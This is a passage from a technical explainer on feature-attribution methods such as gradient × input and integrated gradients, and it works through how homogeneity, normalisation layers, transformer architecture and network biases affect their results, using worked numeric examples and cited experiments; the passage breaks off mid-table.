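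### Different degrees on different cones

Instead of mixing degrees at one input, a network could have one degree for some inputs and another degree for others. Consider

F(x) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)².

At most one of the two units is active at a time. The function has degree 1 where x₁ > x₂, and at (3, 1) gradient × input and IG both give (3, −1). It has degree 2 where x₂ > x₁. At (1, 3) the output is 4, gradient × input gives (−4, 12) and IG gives (−2, 6). Each region is a cone, so the straight path from zero to the input stays in one region, and IG equals gradient × input divided by the degree in that region.

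Suppose x lies on the boundary between a cone of degree 1 and a cone of degree 2. Because F is continuous, F(αx) must equal both αF(x) and α²F(x) for every positive α, so F(x) = 0. In the example, F is zero wherever x₁ = x₂. The same argument works for any two different degrees. If finitely many cones make up the input space, a logit can't change its degree along any path between two inputs without passing through zero. So a logit that stays positive across a connected set of images must have a single degree on that set.

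Wang and colleagues also define a local version of their condition, in which the degree can vary from one small region to another. This version scales the parameters, not the input, and allows an error of ε, so the output no longer has to be exactly zero where the degree changes.

### Weighted homogeneity

So far, scaling has meant multiplying every feature by the same number, but in physical systems the natural scaling can differ between quantities. *Homogeneous Artificial Neural Network* gives the example of a rotating rigid body, whose angular acceleration depends on its angular velocity and the torque on it. Doubling the angular velocity and quadrupling the torque quadruples the angular acceleration, as happens when we replay the same motion at double speed.

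In general, F is weighted homogeneous of degree ν, with positive weights r₁, …, rₙ, if

F(λʳ¹x₁, …, λʳⁿxₙ) = λ^ν F(x) for every positive λ,

where λʳ¹ means λ to the power r₁, and so on. Differentiating in λ at λ = 1 gives the corresponding version of Euler's identity, which the same paper states for a wider class of scalings:

Σᵢ rᵢ xᵢ ∂ᵢF(x) = ν F(x).

The sum suggests the attribution (rᵢ/ν) xᵢ ∂ᵢF(x) for feature i, which is complete when F(0) = 0 and requires only one gradient evaluation. For ν > 0, integrating the gradient along a curved path gives the same attribution. At time t, let feature i have the value t^{rᵢ}xᵢ, so the path runs from 0 at t = 0 to x at t = 1. By the same argument as for ordinary homogeneity, the partial derivative on the path is t^{ν−rᵢ} ∂ᵢF(x). The feature changes at the rate rᵢ t^{rᵢ−1}xᵢ. The product of the two is rᵢ xᵢ ∂ᵢF(x) t^{ν−1}, and integrating it from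 0 to 1 gives (rᵢ/ν) xᵢ ∂ᵢF(x). For the rigid body, the points on the path represent the same motion replayed at increasing speeds, from standstill at t = 0 to full speed at t = 1.

The curved path and the straight path can give different attributions. For example, F(x) = x₁²x₂ + x₂² has degree 4 with weights 1 and 2. At (2, 1), the output is 5 and gradient × input is (8, 6). Multiplying these components by ¼ and ½ gives the curved-path attributions, (2, 3). IG follows the straight path and gives about (2.67, 2.33), which ranks the features in the opposite order from the curved path.

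Using the curved path could be justified if the weights come from the physics, but not if we pick them for convenience, because the path can break the symmetry between features. The product x₁x₂, for example, is weighted homogeneous for every choice of weights. If we choose 1 and 2, the curved path gives the first feature a third of the product and the second two thirds, even at inputs where the two are equal and interchangeable. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that, among methods that integrate along a single path on which no feature reverses direction, IG, which uses the straight line, is the only one that both preserves symmetry and gives the same attributions when we change a feature's units, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius.

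### When only the proportions agree

For some functions without any degree, gradient × input and IG from zero still divide their totals in the same proportions. The simplest are functions of one weighted sum, F(x) = H(w·x), such as a logistic regression, where H is the sigmoid. Let s = w·x. Every partial derivative is wᵢH′(s), so gradient × input gives wᵢxᵢH′(s). On the path from zero the weighted sum is αs, and the average of H′(αs) is (H(s) − H(0))/s. Therefore

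IGᵢ(x) = wᵢxᵢ (H(s) − H(0))/s.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) gives the formulas for the gradient and for IG, and uses them to bound how much each changes between similar inputs. Gradient × input and IG from a zero baseline are both multiples of wᵢxᵢ, whatever H is. Their proportions therefore agree unless H′(s) is zero, in which case gradient × input gives every feature zero. With a nonzero baseline u, IG is proportional to wᵢ(xᵢ − uᵢ), and the proportions generally differ.

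The weighted sum can be replaced by any function N of positive degree k. For F(x) = H(N(x)), the same calculation gives

IGᵢ(x) = xᵢ ∂ᵢN(x) (H(N(x)) − H(0)) / (kN(x)),

while gradient × input is xᵢ ∂ᵢN(x) H′(N(x)). Suppose we pass the logit of the original network A through a sigmoid. At (3, 1) the logit is 7 and the probability is 0.999. Gradient × input gives about (0.0027, 0.0036), which accounts for almost none of the rise in probability from 0.5. IG gives about (0.214, 0.285), which accounts for all of it. Yet in both cases the first feature has 3/7 of the total, as it has for the logit. So on a two-class network without biases, saturation in the final sigmoid shrinks the gradient × input map without changing its pattern. A softmax over three or more classes depends on several differences between logits, and the proportions can then change.

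Functions of this form are essentially the only smooth ones for which the proportions agree at every input. IG is xᵢ ∂ᵢG(x) and gradient × input is xᵢ ∂ᵢF(x), so if they always have the same proportions, the gradients of G and F lie along the same line everywhere. Then, wherever the gradient of F isn't zero, G is locally a function of F, say G = φ(F). Taking radial derivatives of both sides gives F − F(0) = φ′(F) R, so R depends on x only through the output F(x). This means that if two inputs have the same output, scaling them up changes the output in the same way. The output therefore follows the same curve along all rays on which it starts from the same value, up to stretching along the ray, which is what F(x) = H(N(x)) means.

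The mixed example fails this test. Its output is 11 at both (1, 1) and about (1.65, 0), but R is 15 at the first input and about 13.7 at the second. The output responds more strongly to scaling at the first input because more of it comes from the quadratic terms. No function of the output alone can correct for that difference.

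## Normalisation layers and transformers

The rule that divides gradient × input by the degree fails at degree zero, and modern networks contain many layers of that degree. A normalisation layer rescales a list of numbers to a standard size, which keeps the signal in a deep network from growing or shrinking from layer to layer. RMSNorm, the usual normaliser in language models, divides every number by the root mean square of the list:

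yᵢ = wᵢxᵢ / √(m + ε), where m is the mean of the squares xⱼ².

The wᵢ are learned weights, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. ε is usually 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁵, according to *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026). LayerNorm is similar, but it first subtracts the mean of the list and usually adds a learned bias at the end.

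If we ignore ε, multiplying the input by any positive α multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by α, so the output stays the same. Both normalisers therefore have degree 0. If N is either normaliser, any function G(N(x)) of its output also has degree 0, since G(N(αx)) = G(N(x)). This holds even if G contains biases, curved activations or a softmax.

The layers before the normaliser matter more. Scaling the input by α scales the output of ReLU layers without biases by α, and the normaliser cancels this factor. A bias before the normaliser prevents this cancellation because the bias doesn't scale with the input.

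During training, batch normalisation standardises each feature with the mean and variance of the current batch. At test time it uses a fixed mean μ and standard deviation σ from training, so it computes w(x − μ)/σ + b. This is an affine map with bias b − wμ/σ, so it is not homogeneous of any degree unless that bias is zero.

### Attribution at degree zero

When k = 0, Euler's theorem implies that the gradient × input attributions sum to zero, whatever the output is. Scaling the input by a positive factor doesn't change the output, so the gradient is perpendicular to the input. *Observable Propagation* (2023) derives this for LayerNorm, where the gradient contains a projection that removes the direction of the centred input. The gradient's length is inversely proportional to the length of the centred input.

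The attributions can still be informative. Raising one feature shrinks the others after the normaliser's division, and gradient × input shows which features push the output up and which push it down. But the positive and negative attributions always sum to zero, so we can't read them as shares of the output.

IG from a zero baseline fails altogether. Since ∂ᵢF(αx) = ∂ᵢF(x)/α, the formula becomes

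IGᵢ(x) = xᵢ ∂ᵢF(x) ∫₀¹ dα/α,

and this integral is infinite. Completeness doesn't make sense either, because it needs a value F(0). A function of degree 0 is constant along each ray, so its limit at the origin depends on the ray we follow, unless F is constant everywhere.

The integral is finite if the path does not reach the origin. With the baseline βx, for some β between 0 and 1, IG gives feature i the attribution xᵢ ∂ᵢF(x) ln(1/β). The attributions sum to zero because the output is the same at both ends of the path. At β = 1/e (about 0.37), IG equals gradient × input exactly. As β shrinks towards zero, every non-zero attribution grows without limit.

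### What ε does

With ε included, the function is smooth, F(0) exists and IG is finite. But the attributions then depend on ε. Consider

F(x) = x₁ / √(x₁² + x₂² + ε²)

at the input (3, 4). Apart from a constant factor, this is the first output of RMSNorm on two features. (LayerNorm would be a poor example, since with two features its standardised outputs are always close to 1 and −1 unless the features are nearly equal.) Here ε is a length, so ε = 0.001 corresponds roughly to the constant 10⁻⁶ in RMSNorm.

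| ε | Output | Gradient × input | IG from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.6 | (0.384, −0.384) | (3.75, −3.15) |
| 0.000001 | 0.6 | (0.384, −0.384) | (6.41, −5.81) |

The gradient × input attributions don't quite cancel when ε is positive. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact factor for LayerNorm. The sum of the attributions over the layer's inputs is the sum over its outputs times ε/(ε + v), where v is the variance of the inputs. The same calculation for our example gives a sum of 0.6 × ε²/(25 + ε²), which is about 2 × 10⁻⁸ for ε = 0.001.

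For small ε, IG is approximately

(0.6, 0) + (ln(10/ε) − 1) × (0.384, −0.384).

Making ε a thousand times smaller adds 2.65 to the first attribution and subtracts 2.65 from the second. The total stays at 0.6, so completeness still holds. Changing the units of the input has the same effect as changing ε, because F depends only on the ratio of x to ε. If we multiply the input by 1,000 and keep ε at 0.001, IG changes from (3.75, −3.15) to (6.41, −5.81), although the output is still 0.6.

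These large attributions come mostly from a part of the path where the output barely changes. With ε = 0.001, F reaches 99 per cent of its final value in the first 0.14 per cent of the path. After that, F is practically constant, but the two features keep accumulating attributions of opposite sign. About four fifths of the second feature's −3.15 comes from this part of the path. Both attributions exceed 1 in magnitude, a value F can never reach.

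With 300 evenly spaced steps, the upper end of the range that Sundararajan and colleagues found usually sufficient, numerical integration misses almost all of the rise. The attributions are (2.41, −2.41) and sum to 0.003. Even 5,000 steps recover only about half of the 0.6. The completeness check catches this error.

A baseline away from the origin avoids the problem. The output at (0, 5) is zero, and IG from there to (3, 4) gives (0.54, 0.06) for any small ε.

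### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) by a list of numbers, its embedding. Each token also has a residual stream, a list of numbers that starts as the embedding. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward sublayer, which processes each token separately. Each sublayer computes an update and adds it to the stream. At the end, the unembedding matrix converts the stream into logits. Here we treat the embeddings as the input for attribution, so the path from a zero baseline scales them all by the same factor.

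Attention multiplies a query from one token by a key from every token it can attend to, giving scores that a softmax converts into weights that sum to 1. The update is the weighted average of a third set of vectors, the values. Without biases, the queries, keys and values all have degree 1 in the attention layer's input, so the scores have degree 2. The softmax is not homogeneous of any degree, because scaling up the input spreads the scores further apart and concentrates the weights on the highest-scoring token.

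For example, suppose two tokens have the one-dimensional embeddings 2 and 1, and each token's query, key and value equal its embedding. The second token's attention scores are 2 and 1, so its weights are 0.73 and 0.27 and its output is 1.73. Doubling the embeddings raises the scores to 8 and 4 and the output to 3.96, whereas a function homogeneous of degree 1 would give 3.46.

At the original embeddings, gradient × input sums to 2.12, which is 0.39 more than the output. The excess is twice the covariance between scores and values under the attention weights. Ali and colleagues derive this term for centred inputs and conclude that attention generally breaks completeness because the scores depend on the same embeddings as the values.

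*How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) proves that attention would be homogeneous of degree 1 if its weights didn't change when the input was scaled. Models that normalise their queries and keys come close to meeting this condition. The feed-forward network usually has GELU or SiLU activations, which are curved and not homogeneous of any degree.

Putting a normaliser in front of a sublayer gives the sublayer degree 0, since the softmax and any non-homogeneous activations then depend only on the normaliser's output. But the residual stream adds the sublayer's output to the embedding, which has degree 1, so the sum is not homogeneous of any degree.

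Suppose the normaliser divides its input by the input's length, and the sublayer swaps the two resulting numbers and multiplies them by 5. The embedding (3, 4) is normalised to (0.6, 0.8), so the update is (4, 3), and adding it to the embedding gives a stream of (7, 7). A final normaliser then gives 0.71 for the first number, which we take as the output. Doubling the embedding lowers the output to 0.67, and halving it raises the output to 0.74. The output tends to 0.6 as the embedding grows, because the update becomes negligible, and to 0.8 as the embedding shrinks towards zero, because the embedding's own contribution does.

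Gradient × input at (3, 4) sums to −0.05, while the output is 0.71, so even the sign is wrong. IG from zero still diverges if ε is zero, because the update keeps its size while the embedding shrinks, which makes the gradient of the output grow as 1/α near the origin.

### Where the normaliser goes

Transformers differ in where they normalise. According to *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), Llama 3.1 normalises the input of each sublayer (pre-norm), while OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 normalise its output before adding it to the stream. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) analyses Peri-LN, which normalises both the input and the output. The original transformer normalised the stream after each addition (post-norm). In the table, N is a normaliser and f is a sublayer without its normalisers.

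| Design | First sublayer | Degree in the embeddings, ignoring ε |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings pass through a normaliser first, with no way around it | N(x), then anything | 0 |
| Pre-norm | x + f(N(x)) | None |
| Normalised output | x + N(f(x)) | None |
| Peri-LN | x + N(f(N(x))) | None |
| Post-norm | N(x + f(x)) | None, because softmax attention has none |

BERT belongs in the first row because it applies LayerNorm before its first layer. It adds a position vector to each word embedding before that LayerNorm, so the network is homogeneous of degree 0 in the sum of the two vectors. It is not homogeneous in the word embedding alone, because the position vector acts as a bias.

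Many recent language models, including Llama 3.1, have no biases in their linear layers, but this doesn't make them homogeneous of degree 1. The two-number example above has no biases either, and it isn't homogeneous of any degree.

A more general argument covers any transformer that normalises the residual stream just before the unembedding, a design that *Saliency-R1* (2026) describes as typical of language models. Before the learned weights are applied, RMSNorm's output has a root mean square of at most 1. The logits are linear in that output, so they are bounded however large the embeddings are. A homogeneous function of positive degree is unbounded along every ray on which it isn't zero. A logit therefore can't have degree 1, or any other positive degree, unless it is zero everywhere.

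Some trained transformers come close to degree 0. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* studies models that learn to classify inputs regardless of their scale. In a model with two attention layers, each preceded by a LayerNorm and without skip connections, only the bias in the input projection makes the output depend on scale. In a full transformer, the residual stream does too, but the attention updates become longer than the vectors already in the stream, which reduces the stream's influence on the block's output.

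Wang and colleagues' theory assumes that the update of each residual block is approximately homogeneous of degree 1 in its input. A pre-norm update has degree 0, so its radial derivative is zero, and it meets this condition only if the allowed error is as large as the update itself.

### Measurements on trained models

Ali and colleagues compared the sum of the gradient × input attributions with the output on two trained transformers, one classifying film reviews as positive or negative and the other classifying handwritten digits. The sums followed the outputs poorly, and for the digits the two were almost anticorrelated.

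In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem in five vision transformers that reduce an image's resolution in stages. They extended an existing version of layer-wise relevance propagation to these networks, using ordinary gradients wherever it had no rule. The attributions collapsed to exactly zero deep in the network, or grew to several times the right total. The heat maps still located objects well, so the usual localisation tests didn't reveal the failure.

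In language models, ε can matter more than its size suggests. RMSNorm adds ε to the mean square of the embedding, which is small when an embedding of length 1 has thousands of entries. For the model Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, Liu, Sun and colleagues calculate that ε dominates when the length is below about 0.18, and they put ordinary embedding lengths near 1. At length 1, the first normaliser leaves about 3 per cent of the gradient × input sum. On the path from zero to an embedding of that length, ε dominates for a little less than the first fifth, and there the first normaliser does not act like a function of degree 0.

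But normalisers later in the network can extend the 1/α growth much closer to zero. When its input is very small, RMSNorm roughly divides by √ε, which multiplies the signal by up to 1,000. After a few such layers the signal is back to normal size, so the output still depends mainly on the direction of the input. Liu, Sun and colleagues measured this effect by shrinking the embedding of a single token and recording the gradient of the training loss. In the middle of a text, the gradient of Llama 3.1 stayed between 56 and 98 because attention brought in normal-sized values from earlier tokens. At the first position, where there are no earlier tokens to supply such values, the gradients of pre-norm transformers without biases grew in inverse proportion to the embedding's length.

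IG from a zero baseline resembles the second case, since it shrinks every token at once. If the gradient grows as 1/α down to α = 10⁻³⁰, the integral of 1/α over that range is 69, compared with 6.9 if the growth stops at 10⁻³. Evenly spaced steps sample both ranges poorly. For a gradient proportional to 1/α, 50 steps give 4.5 times gradient × input and 1,000 steps give 7.5 times, so the result depends on the number of steps.

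Language models seem to need many integration steps. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested nine step counts between 100 and 1,500. The integration error levelled off at around 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models. Qwen converged more slowly, so the paper used 1,000 steps for it. However, the error can level off while it is still large. In the two-feature example with ε = 0.001, the gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in output is 0.600 at 100 steps and 0.593 at 500, so a user who checked only whether the error was stable would stop there.

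The usual argument for a zero baseline in text is also weaker for transformers. Sundararajan and colleagues reasoned that training gives unimportant words short embeddings, so a zero embedding is the extreme case of an unimportant word. Their text models were a convolutional network and a recurrent network. In a pre-norm transformer, normalisation rescales short and long embeddings to nearly the same size before the first sublayer, as long as ε is negligible, so an embedding's length matters mainly through the residual stream.

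Other baselines keep the path away from the origin. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) applies IG to RoBERTa with four baselines for the ordinary tokens: zero, the mask token, the padding token and the mean embedding. In all four, the special tokens that mark the start, the end and the padding keep their own embeddings. The path is therefore not a ray from the origin even when the ordinary tokens start at zero, so the results for degree 0 don't apply directly.

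Another remedy changes the gradient instead of the baseline. Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights and the normalisers' denominators as constants when they differentiate, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) does the same in a vision transformer. In the two-feature example, this gives the attribution (0.6, 0), which sums to the output but differs from IG's and depends on which factors of the function we choose to treat as constants.

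## Networks with biases

A single bias is enough to make a network lose its homogeneity. Suppose the first ReLU of network A has a bias of −2:

F(x) = 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) − ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂).

At (3, 1), the first ReLU now receives 2 instead of 4, while the second still receives 1, so the output is 4 − 1 = 3. Both ReLUs are on, and near this input F = x₁ + 4x₂ − 4. The bias lowers the output from 7 to 3 but leaves the gradient at (1, 4), so gradient × input is still (3, 4). These attributions sum to 7, but F(x) − F(0) is 3. IG from zero gives (0, 3), which has the correct sum.

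### Boundaries that miss the origin

Without the bias, the first ReLU switches on or off at the line x₁ + x₂ = 0, which passes through the origin. With the bias, it switches at x₁ + x₂ = 2, and the path from zero to (3, 1) crosses this line. The region that contains (3, 1) no longer contains its positive multiple (0.3, 0.1), so the region isn't a cone.

A larger network can have many crossings on one path. The pre-activation of a first-layer ReLU changes at a constant rate along a straight path, so the ReLU switches at most once. The pre-activation of a later-layer ReLU changes slope wherever an earlier ReLU feeding into it switches, so the later ReLU can turn on and off several times.

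A bias doesn't always make a ReLU switch on or off along the path. If the bias is +2 instead of −2, the first ReLU receives 4α + 2 on the way to (3, 1), so it is on for the whole path. The gradient is constant at (1, 4), and both methods give (3, 4). These attributions sum to 7, which is the correct total because the output is 11 and F(0) is 4. At (−3, −1), on the opposite ray, gradient × input gives (0, 0), but IG gives (−3, −1) because the first ReLU stays on for half of the path.

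In the network with bias −2, moving the baseline to (4/3, 2/3) restores the equality. The two boundary lines meet there, so both ReLUs receive zero. Along the straight path from this baseline to the input, each pre-activation changes in proportion to the distance from the baseline, so neither changes sign and the gradient is constant. The attributions are (3 − 4/3) × 1 = 5/3 and (1 − 2/3) × 4 = 4/3, which sum to 3. But a layer with more ReLUs than inputs generally has no point at which all its ReLUs receive zero, and the first layer of a convolutional network usually has many more ReLUs than the image has pixel values.

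### The crossing formula

In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant between crossings. Let α_c be the position of a crossing on the path, between 0 and 1, and let Δg be the jump in the gradient there, meaning the gradient just after the crossing minus the gradient just before it. We can find the average gradient by starting at x and working backwards. At x, the partial derivative is ∂ᵢF(x). Each time we pass a crossing on the way back to zero, we subtract its jump Δgᵢ. That subtraction applies to the whole stretch from 0 to α_c, so it lowers the average by α_c Δgᵢ. Multiplying the average by xᵢ gives

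IGᵢ(x) = xᵢ ∂ᵢF(x) − Σ_c α_c xᵢ Δgᵢ,

where the sum runs over the crossings and each crossing has its own jump.

On the path to (3, 1), the first ReLU receives 4α − 2 and turns on at α = ½, where the gradient changes from (−1, 2) to (1, 4), a jump of (2, 2). The correction is ½ × (3 × 2, 1 × 2) = (3, 1), and subtracting it from the gradient × input attribution of (3, 4) gives the IG attribution of (0, 3). The first feature gets zero attribution because its partial derivative is −1 on the first half of the path and 1 on the second. For the saturating function at x = 2, the slope drops by 1 halfway along the path, so the formula corrects the gradient × input attribution from 0 to 0 + ½ × 2 × 1 = 1.

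Without biases, every boundary that the path meets passes through the origin, so α_c = 0 and the correction vanishes. As the first ReLU's bias becomes more negative, the crossing moves along the path from 0 to 1:

| Bias | Crossing at α | Output at (3, 1) | Gradient × input | IG from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None after the origin | 7 | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
| −1 | ¼ | 5 | (3, 4) | (1.5, 3.5) |
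| −2 | ½ | 3 | (3, 4) | (0, 3) |
| −3 | ¾ | 1 | (3, 4) | (−1.5, 2.5) |
| −5 | None | −1 | (−3, 2) | (−3, 2) |

At a bias of −4, the first ReLU turns off at the input (3, 1), and gradient × input jumps from (3, 4) to (−3, 2). IG reaches (−3, 2) gradually as the bias approaches −4, because the correction for a crossing at α_c = 1 equals the jump.

The formula also bounds the error of numerical IG. With m evenly spaced steps, the sum shifts each crossing by less than 1/m, so the error for feature i is at most the sum of |xᵢΔgᵢ| over the crossings, divided by m. In our example, five steps give (0.6, 3.2) instead of (0, 3).

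### Exact attributions with one hidden layer

For some networks with biases, IG still needs no integration. Take a single unit ReLU(w·x + b) and let s = w·x, which we assume isn't zero. The unit is a function of one weighted sum, so its IG attributions from zero are

wᵢxᵢ (ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(b)) / s.

Because integrated gradients is linear, we can multiply the attributions for each unit in a hidden layer by that unit's output weight and add up the results. In our example, the first unit has s = 4 and b = −2, so its fraction is (2 − 0)/4 = ½. With an output weight of 2, it contributes 2 × ½ × (3, 1) = (3, 1). The second unit has no bias, so its fraction is 1, and it contributes −(3, −2) = (−3, 2). The total is (0, 3), as before.

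DeepLIFT uses this fraction in place of each ReLU's slope. With a zero baseline, DeepLIFT therefore equals IG on every network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, whatever the biases. In deeper networks, the later pre-activations don't change at a constant rate along the path, so the two methods can differ.

### What the biases contribute to the output

Gradient × input sums to 7 at (3, 1), but the output is 3. The missing −4 is the intercept of the linear function that F follows in this region. We can also calculate it from derivatives with respect to the biases. Multiply the input and every bias by a positive α. Each first-layer pre-activation is a weighted sum of inputs plus a bias, so it grows by the factor α. The ReLUs pass this factor on to the next layer, and so on up to the output. As a function of the inputs and biases together, F therefore has degree one, and Euler's theorem gives

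F(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ ∂ᵢF(x) + Σⱼ bⱼ ∂_{bⱼ}F(x),

where ∂_{bⱼ}F is the partial derivative with respect to bias bⱼ. In our example, the first ReLU is on and has an output weight of 2, so the derivative with respect to its bias is 2. The bias term is −2 × 2 = −4, and 7 − 4 = 3.

Two papers from 2019 prove this decomposition. Etmann and colleagues hold the input x fixed and define a function of a second input y by multiplying every bias by ‖y‖/‖x‖. This function is homogeneous of degree one in y and equals the original network at y = x, so they apply Euler's theorem there. Srinivas and Fleuret treat each bias as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1. The enlarged network has no biases, so their identity for such networks applies to it. They illustrate the result with the saturating function, written as a − ReLU(b − x) with a = b = 1. At x = 2, the decomposition assigns 1 to a and 0 to b and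 x, which sums to the output of 1.

Comparing the decomposition with the crossing formula shows what the bias term contains. IG sums to F(x) − F(0), so

Σⱼ bⱼ ∂_{bⱼ}F(x) = F(0) − Σ_c α_c Σᵢ xᵢ Δgᵢ.

With a bias of +2, there are no crossings on the path to (3, 1), and the bias term of 4 is the output at zero. With a bias of −2, the output at zero is 0, and the whole −4 comes from the crossing. Neither method distributes F(0) among the features, and the two differ only in how they treat the crossings.

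The sum must include every constant that acts as a bias. At test time, batch normalisation subtracts a fixed mean, so both papers count the stored means among the biases. Srinivas and Fleuret observe that these implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones. They also extend the decomposition to curved activations. They replace each activation with its tangent line at the current pre-activation and count the tangent's intercept as a bias. For tanh at 1, the value is 0.76 and the slope is 0.42, so the intercept is 0.34. The intercept changes with the input, whereas in a ReLU network the bias term is constant throughout a region.

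The bias term can be large in trained networks. Etmann and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet several times, with penalties of different strengths that make a network more resistant to adversarial perturbations. They compared the gradient × input sum with the difference between the logits of the predicted class and its closest competitor. The median size of the sum was about 40 per cent of the median size of the difference in the least robust network, and almost 100 per cent in the most robust one. (The paper attributes these figures to MNIST in one sentence, but the figure caption and the next paragraph show that they are for ImageNet.) These are ratios of medians over many images, so a ratio near 100 per cent doesn't mean that the bias term is small for each image.

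### Integrating over the biases too

We could also treat the biases as inputs to IG, each with a baseline of zero. The path then scales the input and the biases together. In our example, the first ReLU receives 4α − 2α = 2α, so it is active for every α > 0. Since F is homogeneous of degree one in the inputs and biases together, a single gradient is enough to compute the attributions, which are (3, 4) for the features and −4 for the bias.

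IG over the input alone holds the bias at −2 and gives (0, 3). Both results sum to 3, but the second divides the −4 between the features, with −3 going to the first and −1 to the second. These shares are in proportion to the features' contributions to the first ReLU's pre-activation, 3 and 1.

The joint integral compares the network at x with the same network with its input and biases set to zero. Someone who wants to know why an image received a certain score can usually change the image but not the biases, so the integral over the input alone seems to fit that question better. Srinivas and Fleuret argue for including the biases, pointing out that input gradients don't change when the output bias does, and that their decomposition doesn't require the user to choose a baseline. But the decomposition equals the joint integral from zero, so it has an implicit baseline, just as gradient × input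 does on a degree-one network.

The attributions of individual biases also violate implementation invariance. If we add two output biases of 5 and −5, the function stays the same, but they get attributions of 5 and −5. The total bias term, by contrast, depends only on the function.

A bias isn't a pixel, so its attribution has no obvious place on a heat map. Srinivas and Fleuret solve this for convolutional networks, where a layer adds the same bias at every position in the image. Multiplying the bias by the gradient at each position gives a map. Their method, FullGrad, takes absolute values, rescales each map, enlarges it to the size of the image, and adds up the maps from all the layers and the gradient × input map. Because of the absolute values and the rescaling, the result no longer sums to the output. In their test on a VGG-16, blacking out the pixels that FullGrad rated least important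 changed the output less than blacking out those rated least important by IG or the three other methods they compared.

In *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, Grabska-Barwińska (2020) disputes that the biases explain FullGrad's success. In every layer of VGG-16, she compared the bias maps with maps of each neuron's activity times its gradient. The activity maps were better at identifying the parts of the image that mattered to the network. She credits FullGrad's results to combining maps from many layers, and found that combining activity maps instead worked even better.

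### Near the origin and far from it

The correction for a crossing depends on where the crossing is, not on how far beyond it the input lies. If we double x, the crossing stays at the same point in the input space, so α_c halves while xᵢ doubles, and α_c xᵢ Δgᵢ stays the same. Along the ray through (3, 1), the attributions are:

| Input | Output | Gradient × input | IG from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
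| (0.3, 0.1) | −0.1 | (−0.3, 0.2) | (−0.3, 0.2) |
| (3, 1) | 3 | (3, 4) | (0, 3) |
| (30, 10) | 66 | (30, 40) | (27, 39) |
| (300, 100) | 696 | (300, 400) | (297, 399) |

Before the crossing, the two methods give the same attributions. After it, they differ by a constant (3, 1), while the attributions keep growing. A ReLU network has finitely many regions, so every ray has a last crossing, and beyond it the relative difference shrinks in inverse proportion to the distance from the baseline. It does not shrink for a feature whose partial derivative is zero beyond the last crossing. For example, on the saturating function, gradient × input gives 0 and IG gives 1 however large x becomes.

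The fixed difference also explains the change of ranking that Srinivas and Fleuret criticize in IG. On the diagonal of their function, the gradient jumps by (2, −2) at (1, 1), so IG equals gradient × input minus (2, −2) at every later point. At (1.5, 1.5), this subtraction changes (4.5, 1.5) to (2.5, 3.5), which puts the second feature ahead. At (4, 4), it changes (12, 4) to (10, 6), so the first feature stays ahead.

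The biases also matter less to the output far from the origin. Scaling the input and biases together scales the output by the same factor, so multiplying only the input by 100 gives 100 times the output that the original input would produce with every bias divided by 100. As its input grows, a classifier therefore behaves more like the same network with its biases set to zero.

Two experiments by Grabska-Barwińska fit this prediction. She took more than 20 published ImageNet classifiers and set all their biases to zero without retraining. Six of them kept nearly all their accuracy, and these were the only six without batch normalisation. She also multiplied the pixel values by factors of up to 1,000. Only three networks still performed well at 100 times the original values: VGG-16, VGG-19 and the original Inception. All three are among the six that can do without their biases. The other three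 contain layers that divide each activation by a function of its neighbours, so the scaling argument doesn't apply to them exactly. (Inception has such layers as well, but with different constants, which she suspects make it less sensitive to scale.)

### A test on ImageNet

Ordinary images evidently aren't far enough from the zero baseline for the two methods to agree on networks with biases. In their 2021 ImageNet test, Hesse and colleagues trained each network for 100 epochs, once with biases and once without, and compared the two methods on the validation images. The methods agreed closely only on the networks without biases. Hesse and colleagues used 128 steps for IG, after finding on AlexNet that more steps made little difference.

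| Network | Biases | Difference between the methods (%) | Top-5 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Yes | 79.0 | 79.21 |
| AlexNet | No | 1.2 | 78.54 |
| VGG16 | Yes | 97.8 | 90.44 |
| VGG16 | No | 0.4 | 90.25 |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 93.8 | 92.56 |
| ResNet-50 | No | 0.0 | 91.12 |

The large percentages are hard to interpret because a feature with a tiny IG attribution can have a very large relative difference. For each feature of each image, Hesse and colleagues divide the absolute difference between the two attributions by the absolute IG attribution, then average over all features and images. If the bias in our example were −1.9, IG would give (0.15, 3.05) and gradient × input would still give (3, 4). The relative differences would be 1,900 per cent for the first feature and 31 per cent for the second, an average of about 966 per cent.

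The measure also doesn't separate scale from pattern. An attribution of zero everywhere would score exactly 100 per cent, as would one that doubles every IG attribution and produces the same heat map. So the 97.8 per cent for VGG16 shows that the two methods return very different numbers, but not how different their heat maps look.

Accuracy fell by 0.67 percentage points for AlexNet, 0.19 for VGG16 and 1.44 for ResNet-50. Hesse and colleagues trained only one model per setting because training takes a lot of compute, and they expected little variation between runs. Without repeated runs, it's hard to tell whether a drop as small as VGG16's is real, although all three networks lost some accuracy.

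They also tested the quality of the attributions on AlexNet by blurring parts of each image in an order set by the attributions. Two scores track the logit of the correct class. For "keep positive", the logit should stay high as features are blurred from least to most positive. For "keep negative", it should stay low in the corresponding test for negative features. The other two scores track accuracy, which should stay high if the features with the largest absolute attributions are blurred last ("keep absolute") and fall quickly if they are blurred first ("remove absolute").

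| AlexNet | Method | Keep positive (higher is better) | Keep negative (lower is better) | Keep absolute (higher is better) | Remove absolute (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With biases | IG | 7.57 | 1.67 | 25.22 | 11.12 |
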